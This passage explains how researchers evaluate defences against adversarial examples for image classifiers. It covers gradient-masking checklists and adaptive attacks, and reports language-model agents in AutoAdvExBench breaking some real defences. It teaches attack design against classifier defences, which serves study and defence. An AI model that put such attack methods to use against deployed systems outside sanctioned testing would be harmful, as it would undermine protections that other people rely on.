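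Popovic and colleagues did not run a hard-label attack. An ordinary one might also have missed the problem, because random labels disrupt its search. If a black-box attack fails for this reason, the second sign on the list does not appear, which can make masking look less likely. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the list but concede that this would not catch every case.

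Carlini and colleagues call their much longer list of checks "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some useless defences to pass every check, and they note that adversarial training, one of the strongest defences, fails some.

### Adaptive attacks

Lists of checks are limited because each new defence can fail in a new way. To build an adaptive attack, the evaluator studies how the particular defence works and why existing attacks might fail on it, then designs an attack that avoids the problem. HopSkipJump with its default settings is not adaptive, but making it vote over repeated queries or search over the smaller image that the classifier receives would be a step towards an adaptive attack.

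Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they studied in 2020, although nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. Many designers had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the designers' and focused on the most important part of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues list hard-label attacks among the tools for attack objectives that are hard to differentiate.

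Checks such as adding steps or restarts are more informative once an attack fits the defence, because a badly aimed attack can also stop improving. One of the 13 defences uses a separate adversarially trained detector for each class. Its designers' attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors, although an attacker needs to fool only one. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time and cut the robust accuracy of one version from 30% to 11%. Doubling the steps and restarting ten times lowered it by only about one more point, which helped convince them that they were close to the true figure.

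Tramèr and colleagues insisted that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* with agents built on language models. Each agent received a defence's paper and code, and had to produce images that fooled the defence. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 simplified versions written as teaching exercises. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The best agent on the real defences broke 21%. These figures are for models from early 2025 and are probably well out of date, because coding agents have improved so much since then.

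Language models can also apply the checks. In 2024, Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and an image of the SABRE paper, and told it which part to look at. GPT-4 correctly identified the accuracy reported at an L∞ limit of 0.5 as impossible.

Automation could reduce the need to use hard-label attacks in place of adaptive ones. Researchers often run a hard-label attack because it needs no knowledge of the defence, while an adaptive attack takes expert work. If an agent can do that work cheaply, researchers have less reason to stop at the hard-label result. The benchmark's designers note that gradient-free attacks are enough to break many defences, so an agent might well try one first.

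A separate script can check an agent's adversarial examples, like anyone else's. An agent's failure to find any is much weaker evidence, especially if the agent also fails on defences that people have already broken. A hard-label attack is still a useful second test of an agent's work because it does not depend on the gradient code that went wrong in SABRE.
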